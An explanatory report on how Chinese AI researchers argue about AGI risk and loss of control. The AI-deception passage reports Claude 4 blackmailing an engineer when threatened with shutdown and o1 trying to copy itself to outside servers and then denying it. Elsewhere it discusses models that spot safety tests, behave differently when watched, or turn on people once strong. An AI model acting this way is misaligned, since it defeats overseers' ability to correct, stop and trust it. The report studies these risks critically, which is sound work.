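# What Chinese AI researchers say about the risk of artificial general intelligence and the arrival of artificial brains

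## Who are the Chinese researchers in this debate, and how should their public statements be read?

Computer scientists in China have argued in public since the 2000s about whether people can build machines as capable as themselves, how soon that might happen, and whether such machines would endanger humanity. Their answers differ widely. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that works on AI risk, reports that Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has told the United Nations Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction. Gao Wen, director of the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, described human-level AI in 2024 as a distant possibility, according to Sheehan's *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024). Huang Tiejun of Peking University argued in 2015 that engineers could match the human brain by approximating it,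 physically or in simulation. He has predicted that such machines will arrive around 2045, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in Logogram, a newsletter on Chinese AI.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do all, or nearly all, of the intellectual tasks a person can do. In older Chinese writing, the usual term is "strong AI" (强人工智能), though some authors also use it for machine consciousness or for superintelligence, which is AI that surpasses people in every aspect of intelligence. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies more or less expect AGI without giving superintelligence much thought.

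An artificial brain, or brain-like machine (类脑机), reproduces the structure and signalling of a biological brain in hardware or simulation. Brain-inspired AI borrows principles from neuroscience without copying a whole brain. Both terms refer to how a machine is built, whatever its capability.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Loss of control, in the narrower sense, means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, could lead to this. Chinese authors discuss this route as much as Western authors now do.

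Researchers' forecasts for AGI can differ by decades depending on how they define it. In *大模型及其发展趋势* ("Large models and their development trends"), a briefing from AIR, an AI institute at Tsinghua University, the speaker credits ChatGPT with being the first system to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, but puts "true" AGI ten or even twenty years away. Anyone who measures human-level AI by the Turing test would have to say it has already arrived. Song-Chun Zhu, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, calls his own creation Tong Tong the first AGI agent in an interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*. Tong Tong is a simulated child who began with toys on a desktop and moved on to an apartment, a kindergarten and a small virtual town. Zhu defines AGI as an agent that learns to grow step by step, so a system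 far short of adult ability can count. Geopolitechs adds that Chinese companies often have no agreed definition even internally, and that what their staff say about AGI is frequently personal opinion.

### People and institutions

In this report, a Chinese researcher is someone who works in China. Chinese-born scientists at foreign universities and companies speak under different pressures, so the report identifies them as such whenever it cites them. Nationality would be a poor criterion. Zhang Ya-Qin, founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), is one of the best-known voices on AI risk in Beijing, yet Tsinghua AIR lists among his honours the Friendship Award, which the Chinese government gives to foreign experts. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, spent thirty years at American universities before returning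 to China in 2004 as a dean at Tsinghua. Zhu taught in the United States for many years, and Zhou Bowen, who runs Shanghai AI Laboratory, worked there for IBM for over a decade.

Given these careers, shared reading and shared colleagues may explain why a Chinese warning resembles a Western one. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the two scientific communities reached the same conclusion separately. In a small example from Logogram, Zhou introduced a graph of safety against capability soon after METR, an American group that tests AI models, had published a similar one.

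Professors matter more here than they would in Washington. Chinese academics fill the government's advisory bodies, while business leaders, Sheehan observes, show less appetite than American executives for shaping public debate. Gao Wen has led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. Zheng Nanning briefed the same body in April 2025 and a few months later warned a Shanghai conference about loss of control, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* relates. (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and favours international cooperation on it.)

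The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national academy, runs research institutes, including the centre for AI ethics and governance that Zeng Yi directs. It also gives leading scientists the title of academician. Zhang Bo, who holds that title, helped set up Tsinghua's AI research group in 1978. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and the policy scholar Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, are also at Tsinghua. Huang Tiejun is at Peking University, the other leading centre, where Gao Wen has been a dean.

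Besides the universities, the debate includes two state-backed laboratories, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and Shanghai AI Laboratory. BAAI, a nonprofit founded in 2018 and chaired by Huang, built Wudao, one of China's first large language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and the basis of current chatbots). Shanghai AI Laboratory produces much of the country's technical research on AI safety. Several of these institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. The recurring companies are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance, Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models.

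### How much freedom they have

All of these people speak in a one-party state. According to Logogram, prudent researchers do not voice beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and a prominent figure may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But where the leadership has not yet settled on a view, scholars have considerable room to comment on their own fields, and what they choose to say gives some indication of what they think.

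It helps to know which questions the Party has settled. One is the priority of development. Sheehan notes that policy advisers like to repeat the Party phrase "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". How dangerous AGI is has been a much more open question. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that people could lose control of AGI but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought this unlikely in the near term. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, carried a warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that readers disagreed about whether this signalled policy or only the journal's own view. If the warning becomes the official line, we will learn less about what scientists privately believe from their later warnings,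 because they will risk nothing by giving them.

Press coverage gives a rough idea of the limits on public statements. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) analysed 61 mainland Chinese pieces about four Western essays on superintelligence. About 85 percent reported the essays without taking a position on them. Only 43 percent mentioned competition between the United States and China, although it is a central theme of all four essays. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of an essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. The author thinks editors probably made such cuts without orders. Journalists are not scientists, but the pattern suggests that we can infer almost nothing about a Chinese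 researcher's opinion from silence about authoritarian uses of AI, and somewhat more from silence about extinction, which the researcher could have raised.

Huang's case shows how much room Chinese researchers have to speak publicly. The Wire China's *China’s AI Industry* describes him as a Party member of almost three decades. In 2023 he nevertheless signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, calling for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4.

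### Are the warnings staged for foreigners?

Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI recalled in Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) that, after ChatGPT appeared, some influential people said China does not care about AI risk. A more suspicious version of this view is that Chinese scientists do issue warnings, but that these are insincere and meant to reassure foreigners while China presses ahead with AI.

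Logogram tested that idea against where the statements were made. Most of the statements the essay cites are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms. Many come from speeches given to wholly Chinese audiences and not promoted in English. They would mainly have influenced opinion inside China, which makes them a very poor way to deceive anyone else. The timing is also evidence against the idea. Gao and Huang co-authored a paper on the risks of AGI in 2021, before ChatGPT and two years before the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in Britain.

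This reply works well for individuals but less well for official bodies. CnAISDA launched on the sidelines of an international summit in Paris, and an English-language article presented it as China's version of an AI safety institute, but it shows few signs of testing models or doing other domestic work. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) conclude that the experts involved appear genuinely concerned about catastrophe, while the government probably backs the organisation mostly because it wants to take part in global discussions.

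Some statements reach both audiences. In April 2026, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin signed a declaration in London with Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings the two men helped start. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) announced it in English. A week earlier, Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) had reported to Chinese readers the declaration's most pointed claim, that within a year groups with little technical skill might master some of the cyberattack methods that states now use.

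Researchers who address a domestic audience may still be motivated by vanity. Logogram finds it plausible that some experts comment on AI safety largely to place themselves among the world's farsighted technologists, and considers this more likely the more recent and superficial their engagement is. The essay also covers only three scientists, chosen partly because they are among the most vocal. It shows that a real debate is taking place in Chinese, but surveys are needed to estimate how many researchers share the worry.

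### Reasons to sound alarmed, and reasons to sound calm

Zhang Bo has a commercial interest in the subject. He is chief scientist of RealAI, a Beijing company that sells tools for protecting AI systems and detecting forgeries. When RealAI launched a detector of deepfakes (faked images, video or sound) in July 2021, *基于第三代人工智能的DeepReal深度伪造内容检测平台推出* (Ma, 2021), a report for the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, linked the product to Zhang's idea of a "third generation" of AI that would be safe, reliable and trustworthy. China Daily (2021) said the same theory was the foundation of a RealAI platform with users in government, finance and critical infrastructure. The company's chief executive, Tian Tian, has used stronger language. When RealAI launched another detector, he warned that if people do not deal with AI safety now, "we may not get another chance" (Sun, 2024, *China’s RealAI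 Launches World’s First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool*).

Zhang's commercial incentive is a reason to discount some of his statements more than others. RealAI's products deal with forged video and attacks on existing models, so the incentive applies mostly to what he says about the defects of present systems. It explains less of his concern about machines that surpass people, since a deepfake detector would not address that risk. Logogram also reports that in 2022 he dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to create weapons, which would be surprising if he were exaggerating every threat to increase sales.

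Other incentives encourage researchers to sound calm, or at least optimistic. Laboratories depend on state support at a time when the state wants growth, and companies need investors. Zhu says most people in companies who talk about AGI use the term to raise funds and attract attention. He runs an institute with a rival approach and its own candidate AGI, so his complaint deserves as much scrutiny as the companies' claims.

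### Anquan: safety or security?

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and translators don't always choose the same one. Chinese drafters gave a standard for generative AI the English title "Basic security requirements". Translators at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington mention that title in a note to CSET's *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, but they translate *anquan* as "safety" in most cases. A Chinese sentence about AI *anquan* may concern a machine that escapes control, a hacked server or a forbidden political opinion.

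The ambiguity has already caused a dispute. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of AI *anquan* commitments, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took them as evidence that Chinese and foreign thinking about catastrophic risk is very similar. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disagreed. It pointed to standards that China's internet regulator issued three months after the pledge, with input from ten of the seventeen signatories. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) also links the national standards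 to the leadership's worry about content the Party finds objectionable.

This objection is sound when a corporate pledge is read as a statement about extinction, but it does not apply to everything a scientist says under the heading of *anquan*. The 2021 paper by Gao, Huang and their colleagues has "security risks" in its English title and deals with a self-improving AGI that surpasses human ability. A Chinese think tank's "AI security" white paper, available in English in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), mentions Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk when explaining what the term covers.

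Context usually makes the meaning clear. When the Party leadership called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, Sheehan concluded that the leaders meant large-scale threats to public safety, because the clause followed passages on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biological hazards, while online content had a separate section. Which threats they meant remained unclear, and later official commentaries gave mixed signals.

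### Weighing a statement

Gao Wen's record shows why a single quotation is a poor guide to a researcher's views. In 2021 he and his co-authors wrote that a runaway increase in machine intelligence would by default end in catastrophe unless people took sufficient countermeasures. In 2024 he called AGI distant. In December 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had urged a slower pace and Beijing had dismissed some of the warnings as fearmongering, he told a forum in Hong Kong that "Development is paramount". Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays the remark from the *South China Morning Post*, along with his view that restrictions should fall on systems able to exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. These positions are compatible, since someone can think AGI is far off, and dangerous without preparation, and still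 see no reason to stop work now.

Vague statements are harder to use. In one part of the 2021 paper, "consciousness" seems to mean whatever lets people learn from few examples, and the authors want AGI to develop it. Elsewhere it is what leads a machine to evade human control. Logogram points out this confusion, which leaves the reader unsure exactly what the authors fear. Huang's 2015 claim that the world would know by 2025 whether machines can surpass people can at least be checked.

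Public statements can also be compared with conduct. Huang has called for as much investment in responding to risks as in development, but BAAI, the academy he chairs, has not been a major producer of safety research. Zhou makes similar appeals, and his Shanghai laboratory does a great deal of safety research. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that no Chinese company had fulfilled the safety commitments it signed at the 2024 summit in Seoul, though compliance was patchy worldwide. The newsletters listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* report some progress by October 2026, including a new safety department at ByteDance and curbs on the use of Kimi for cyberattacks. Inaction counts less against a professor than against a company, because a professor may have no budget to redirect.

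As a working rule, a statement deserves the most weight if the researcher made it in Chinese, to a Chinese audience, before the subject was fashionable or officially approved. It should also include a mechanism or a date specific enough to be proved wrong, and the researcher's institution should since have backed it with money or staff. A statement that lacks most of these features is better read as evidence of what someone in the researcher's post finds it useful to say.

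## Which Chinese researchers say AGI could threaten humanity, and on what grounds?

Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao, Zhang Bo and Huang Tiejun have all publicly warned that people could lose control of machines more capable than themselves. Zeng explicitly mentions human extinction, and Yao refers to "existential risks". Gao Wen put his name to a similar warning in 2021. Zhou Bowen focuses more on the remedy, since his main complaint is that safety research lags behind capability research. These researchers agree far more on the conclusion than on the reasons for it, and some of the reasons are much better than others.

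Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the concern to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. One of the first substantial arguments from China is a 2021 paper by Huang, Gao and five colleagues.

### The 2021 paper on AGI

Liu Yuqing, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, tried to identify where the danger from AGI would come from, how to assess it and what to do about it. They complained that universities and companies in China were paying more attention to developing AI than to the security of AGI. The paper appeared in Chinese in an engineering journal and was funded by a Chinese Academy of Engineering project on AI strategy.

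They name three sources of risk. One is that people cannot explain why a model produced a given output. Their example is a medical system running on a neurocomputer, a machine that signals in spikes as nerve cells do. Doctors could estimate how often its diagnoses were right, but would not know which factors it had used or whether noise had affected the result.

Another source of risk is unreliable algorithms and hardware, but the examples are ordinary engineering failures that fall far short of extinction. A European rocket failed because a number had more digits than the hardware could hold, and a wrong assumption in trading software contributed to a stock market crash that the authors say cost more than a trillion dollars.

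The authors attribute the threat to humanity to what they call the uncontrollability of consciousness. Engineers can control an AGI in its initial state, but it can then write its own rules for further development, probably better ones than people would write. Each round of improvement speeds up the next until the system is far beyond human understanding.

Liu and colleagues assess the danger by looking at capability, motivation and behaviour. For capability, they borrow an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human skills form a landscape and the rising sea marks what computers can do. The critical moment comes when the water reaches AI design. On motivation, they warn that a system that obeys while it is weak may not obey once it is strong, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn" in his book *Superintelligence*. They argue that behaviour is a principal-agent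 problem, which arises when someone relies on a representative who knows more than they do. An AGI could adapt its conduct to its situation, so good results in early tests would not justify trusting it later.

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AGI that can redesign itself will come to exceed human ability by a wide margin.
2. People cannot read its aims from its inner workings.
3. They cannot infer its aims from tests either, because a capable system can choose how to behave in a test.
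4. Nothing guarantees that its aims will favour people.

This is why the authors expect catastrophe by default, and why they want people to design a controlled intelligence explosion in advance.

Evidence for the third premise has grown since 2021. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of an assessment backed by more than thirty countries, Fattahi (2026) reports that models have learned to tell safety tests from real use, which makes the tests less reliable. The first premise is still a conjecture. Liu and colleagues call the analytical abilities of AGI "theoretically limitless" and do not discuss how shortages of chips, energy or experimental data might slow its growth. They take the fourth premise largely from Bostrom and cite his book again for several of their remedies. The paper is good evidence that senior Chinese engineers took the argument seriously, but not that they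 arrived at it on their own.

The paper's weakest point is its use of the word "consciousness". Logogram picked out two senses, humanlike learning and escape from control, but the paper uses others too. In the introduction, consciousness appears alongside values and a worldview and helps make AGI a "machine with a soul". Later, consciousness raises the legal question of whether an AGI is a person or property, and there the word seems to refer to inner experience.

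The reference to consciousness seriously weakens the paper's discussion of motivation, which says obedience becomes doubtful once AI both surpasses people in every ability and possesses consciousness. Read literally, this means a superhuman system with no inner life would be nothing to worry about. But a system that plans, conceals its aims and improves itself satisfies all four premises whether or not it feels anything.

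For the research stage, Liu and colleagues recommend interpretable models, a design based on the structure of the brain, strict limits on the machine's values, and standard components and training methods. Their most concrete proposal divides the system into a network that represents values and a second network that chooses actions under its guidance. Because the values network is hard to constrain directly, engineers add explicit rules to the action network. A separate monitor, which Liu and colleagues compare to an immune system, checks the sequence of actions and interrupts any that go against the intended values.

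For AGI in use, they go through Bostrom's four ways of choosing a machine's motives and acknowledge the difficulties. Designers can write in the rules or goals directly, keep the machine's ambitions small, start with an agent whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent, or specify a process by which the machine works out what is right. One difficulty is that a machine told to make people smile might simply stimulate their facial muscles.

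They then recommend instilling human values through evolutionary algorithms, which generate rules at random and keep those that score best, or through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for desired behaviour. Logogram points out that in the next paragraph they call it extremely difficult to reproduce the way human values evolved, and say only whole-brain emulation could do it. Their plan for safe values therefore relies on copying the brain, as does Huang's forecast for AGI. Their conclusion is also inconsistent with their earlier claim that "learning to learn" is the basis of AGI, because they now want an AGI that serves people passively and does not learn on its own initiative.

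### Zhang Bo: intelligence against control

Zhang Bo has said that if people want intelligent machines, "we cannot make them completely obey human 'control'", because intelligence requires some freedom and initiative. A machine with freedom will sometimes do things that nobody ordered, so human control becomes less complete as machines grow more intelligent. Zhang expects people to lose control altogether if machines surpass them.

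One could reply that freedom to choose the means is different from freedom to choose the end. A chess program finds moves its programmers never imagined, but it doesn't decide to stop playing chess. Zhang's premise establishes only that people cannot dictate every step an intelligent machine takes. To conclude that people would lose control, he also needs to show either that the freedom spreads from means to ends or that a free choice of means is dangerous enough already. The second seems easier to defend, because a system that is free to choose how it completes a task might find that the quickest way involves getting around its supervisors.

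Zhang's own research programme also gives reason to doubt that intelligence and control strictly conflict. He divides the history of AI into generations. Expert systems, which followed rules written by people, were rigid and limited. Machine learning from data is more capable but lacks robustness, controllability and explainability. His "third generation" would combine knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power to correct those faults. If it worked, machines would become both more capable and more controllable. Zhang probably means a trade-off that engineers can improve but not eliminate.

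Researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence. At a conference in Wuzhen in 2022, Zhang said that instead "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". By losing control, he meant that engineers cannot fully predict or explain how neural networks behave. People could still switch all of them off, so his remark is evidence that the technology is unreliable, not that humanity has already been unable to stop a machine.

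It still gives some reason to worry about the future, since engineers who cannot make a crude system behave as intended may do no better with a sophisticated one. But this doesn't necessarily follow, because more capable models often follow instructions better.

Zhang has warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", by which Logogram thinks he means long-term goals, awareness of its situation and the ability to plan. He has also speculated that fully aligning a language model with people would require giving it self-awareness. If self-awareness and subjective consciousness are roughly the same thing, complete alignment would require the property he warns about. He avoids this problem by saying that machine intelligence need not resemble human intelligence, so complete alignment is unnecessary.

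For now, he recommends fairly conventional measures. He thinks law and public scrutiny should deal with deliberate misuse. For accidents, he recommends rigorous evaluation, supervision from research through to use, and remedies prepared in advance. By 2023 he also wanted developers to build evaluations and predictions into the design of autonomous systems. Logogram compares this to later legal requirements in California and the European Union.

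### Andrew Yao: deception without proofs

In June 2025, Andrew Yao said: "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people." Such deception would limit what an evaluation of a model can establish. MIRI cites the remark from the *South China Morning Post*, along with his call for attention to existential risks. A month later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Yao said that AGI is arriving faster than people anticipated and lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms, according to *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025).

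The two remarks are stronger together. Yao won his Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, a field in which a programmer can prove, for example, that a sorting routine will put any list in order. Nobody has a comparable proof that a large neural network will behave well, so developers must rely on observing what it does. If a network is intelligent enough to deceive them, those observations are unreliable, and they have no good grounds for trusting it, however well it has behaved.

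There was already some evidence of AI deception when he spoke. Dawn's *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* (2025) describes how Anthropic's Claude 4 blackmailed an engineer over an extramarital affair when threatened with being unplugged. OpenAI's o1 tried to copy itself to outside servers and then denied it.

These cases show that some models can deceive, but Yao makes the stronger claim that models will. Intelligence gives a model the means to deceive but not obviously a motive, and most of the disagreement is about where a motive would come from. A common answer is that any system pursuing a goal has some reason to mislead people who might interrupt it. The blackmail case fits that answer, but the model's operation was under threat, so it is weak evidence of how often models deceive in ordinary use.

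A deceptive system could endanger humanity only if it also had enough power to do great harm. In the Shanghai interview, Yao attributed this part of the argument to several experts who, he said, think AI may become smarter than people once AGI arrives and then prove hard to control. He also said that nobody can predict what AI will do to society, but that people everywhere can live better if they manage its safety well.

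### Zeng Yi: no reason to protect us

In July 2023, Zeng Yi warned the UN Security Council of both short-term and long-term risks from AI, and gave a different reason for each. The United Nations press account gives human weakness as the reason for both, while MIRI's quotation includes only his long-term reason. Both reasons appear in Zeng's own text, in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023).

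Zeng's short-term argument is about systems like those of 2023. He holds that they process information without real understanding and have no grasp of human life or death, but that they can exploit human weaknesses and people have not found a way to protect themselves. He concludes that such systems could cause human extinction.

Zeng does not explicitly say how exploiting someone's weakness would lead to killing everyone. But most of the briefing is about weapons, diplomacy and the decision to use nuclear arms, and he warns that working with AI could overload the people who are supposed to be in control. He may mean that a system without understanding could mislead or overwhelm the people who decide on war. If so, his demand that people keep the final decision over nuclear weapons is a sensible response. He would still need a separate argument for how a terrible war would lead to extinction.

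His long-term argument concerns superintelligence, and it is more complete.

1. A superintelligence will stand as far above people as people stand above ants.
2. It will protect people only if it has a reason to.
3. People have not given it a practical reason, and finding one may take decades.

If superintelligence arrives first, humanity's survival will depend on luck. The comparison with ants comes from an interview in March 2024, which MIRI quotes.

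An AI with overwhelming power could endanger people without having any reason to harm them, if it were indifferent to them and its projects needed the space they occupy. Builders who pour concrete over an ants' nest, for example, have nothing against the ants. This explanation, already implicit in Zeng's comparison, is simpler than competition for resources, which he mentioned in the 2024 interview as something "many people" believe.

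In a February 2026 interview with a commentator from *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, Zeng addressed the better objection that engineers might train the machine to care about people from the start. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) published excerpts in English. Zeng expects the usual way of giving a model human values, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to fail with superintelligence. In this method, people judge the model's answers and training steers it towards those they prefer. He also says many of a superintelligence's thoughts and actions would be incomprehensible to people. That would explain why the method would fail, since people can't usefully rate what they don't understand.

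Zeng would rather the machine develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism. In 2023 he suggested that people might also need to treat one another, other species and the environment better. This is the least convincing part of his case, because a good example influences only someone who already cares about fairness or gratitude, and a machine might care about neither. A machine that formed its own morality might also reach conclusions that people find appalling. Zeng concedes that a superintelligence that people hope will be "super-altruistic" might turn out "super-malevolent".

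His emphasis seems to have shifted. In the published excerpts from 2026, he does not repeat the claim of a short-term extinction risk. He says developers can handle familiar problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation through repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation, and he warns of catastrophe only from superintelligence. Zeng's undated slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, list AI that evolves to use human limitations for its own goals among the *long-term* risks. They also propose moving from risk prevention to "symbiosis" between people and machines.

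Zeng made a more cautious version of his case in April 2026, on a panel convened by the American senator Bernie Sanders. MIRI quotes him as saying that we have neither scientific evidence nor a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk. This argument does not depend on the comparison with ants or on what a superintelligence would want, and it leaves the burden of proof with whoever proposes to build one. An opponent could respond by producing a method that works, or by arguing that nobody can develop one until there are more advanced systems to test it on.

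### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line

Zhou Bowen recommends that AI safety and capability advance together, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He calls this recommendation the "AI-45° Law".

A slope of 45 degrees means one unit of safety for every unit of capability, but the two have no common unit, and anyone can change the angle by rescaling an axis. Equal progress would also leave any existing gap unchanged, so if safety is already behind, it has to advance faster than capability for a while to catch up. The rule is useful mainly as a reminder that a laboratory should not celebrate a jump in capability when its safety work has not advanced.

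The paper that presents the rule also proposes a plan called the "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI". It adapts the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning: noticing associations, predicting the effects of an intervention, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. In Zhou's version, basic training makes a model approximately aligned with human wishes. "Intervenable" techniques then let people inspect and correct it. "Reflectable" techniques have the model examine its own actions and refine its understanding of human values. Zhou and colleagues thought OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had already reached part of the reflectable layer.

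Logogram doubts the arrangement. The ladder places machine unlearning, which removes unwanted knowledge or behaviour from a model, below learning from human feedback, although both often use similar kinds of further training. Some other entries are goals and not yet working techniques, such as "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems too capable for people to check unaided. It is also unclear how well the listed methods would work on a human-level machine.

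His laboratory's work largely bears out the rule, at least in quantity. Logogram credits the laboratory with much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. In *Import AI 422*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses a Chinese report on frontier risks that is probably the laboratory's own. Its researchers put models into a simulated environment to see whether the models would collude. They found a small amount of collusion, apparently most in a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Clark found that the risks studied matched those in American companies' reports almost one for one.

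Tests of this kind measure how dangerous a model is but do not make it safer. On Zhou's graph, they would help to locate the point but not move it upwards. The SafeWork project is meant to move it, and Zhou presents the project as a change from making AI safe to making safe AI. Its main model, SafeWork-R1, learns from examples of step-by-step reasoning and then through reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Logogram sees no fundamental difference from the way other leading models are trained. Much of the remaining SafeWork research deals with checking AI-written code, reducing false statements and saving computing power. The laboratory has backed Zhou's rule with staff and publications, but it has not shown that safety can keep up with capability.

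### Huang Tiejun's spear and shield

Huang Tiejun signed the pause letter of March 2023, but by mid-2025 he was arguing for nearly the opposite. An interviewer asked him that year whether advancing both capability and safety was contradictory. Huang drew on the Chinese word for "contradiction", which joins the characters for spear and shield, and said that one should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp.

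He did not renounce the letter, and in the same interview he claimed that it was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5. Logogram considers this implausible, since OpenAI had released other major models in the meantime, including o1. A six-month pause is compatible with a stronger shield if people use the time to work on the shield, but it is hard to reconcile with a permanent policy of sharpening the spear as fast as possible.

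Whether defensive AI is enough depends on the danger. If criminals use AI to break into computers, it makes sense for defenders to use equally good AI to find and repair the weaknesses first. Loss of control is harder to defend against, because the attacking AI would be choosing its own target. Huang has said that the scary thing about AI is that it learns almost everything and runs thousands of times faster than people. If so, human defenders could keep up only with help from AI they can trust, so Huang's answer depends on solving the problem that the 2021 paper left open.

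His fear has always been mixed with hope. In 2015 he imagined a "super brain" that would be less narrow-minded than people, and thought humanity might merge into its evolution, but he admitted it could be an angel or a devil. Later he said AGI's mission was to protect and extend human civilisation, including in space. He also distinguishes sudden dangers, such as the atomic bomb, from slow ones that are hard to measure, such as pollution from chemical fertilisers, and he counts the flood of poor machine-written text among the slow ones. A 2024 forecast that machines would be able to do anything people can led him to ask what would be left for people to do, a worry about human purpose at least as much as survival.

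### What the joint statements asked for

Several of these researchers have also signed statements with foreign colleagues. Their signatures show that they agreed with a claim or a demand, but not which argument persuaded them, because most of the statements are short and the signatories have different reasons.

According to MIRI, Zeng signed the 2023 pause letter, as Huang did, and also the statement on extinction that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published that May. Its single sentence places the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It doesn't call for any specific law or limit, so people who disagree about much else could sign it. The Carnegie Endowment notes that prominent members of China's AI community took part, and sees this as one of the steps that led to the founding of CnAISDA.

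Just before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Yao and several other Chinese academics who were due to attend joined Western experts in signing a statement that called advanced AI an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades. They wanted an international regulator, mandatory registration and auditing of advanced systems, and procedures for shutting systems down immediately. They also said developers should spend 30 percent of their research budgets on safety.

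The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Oxford that October. According to Tsinghua AIR, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded them with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the later meetings. In Beijing in 2024, scientists recommended red lines that AI development should not cross. In Venice the same year, they called AI safety a "global public good". The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 dealt with misalignment, in which a machine's aims do not match human intentions. Jin describes its statement as the first global call to keep AI under human control, which is hard to reconcile with what Yao and others had signed in 2023.

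In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This goes well beyond a six-month pause because the ban has no end date. China Daily's editors mentioned the call and its support among AI pioneers when introducing their interview with Zeng, but didn't say whether he had signed it. Zeng's advice in the interview was milder. He thought it better "to slow down a bit" and build a foundation for safety, and he said countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development.

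The Sanders panel in April 2026 brought the subject back to Chinese readers, though it produced no joint text. Xue Lan complained there that existing agreements on AI are fragmented and less effective than they should be. AI Frontiers reports that a prominent Chinese commentary, republished by several sites, stressed Sanders's fears about human survival and his idea of a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. In *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026), Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argued for less ambitious steps: joint risk assessment, more academic collaboration and coordination against malicious users.

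Eleven days before that panel, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were in London for the fifth dialogue. The London signatories focused mostly on criminals and terrorists who might use AI to launch cyberattacks or design pathogens, and mentioned loss of control only briefly, as one of the wider risks to come. In 2022, Zhang Bo had dismissed the use of AI to make weapons. Four years later, his Tsinghua colleagues warned that AI systems already outperform specialists with doctorates on tasks relevant to pathogen design.

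The London demands are also the most detailed of the series. The signatories want governments and developers to agree on levels of cyber capability that trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They want these levels fixed by legal agreement because they do not think voluntary promises are enough. They also ask developers to verify the identity of people who use the most dangerous capabilities, and governments to require screening of synthetic DNA orders.

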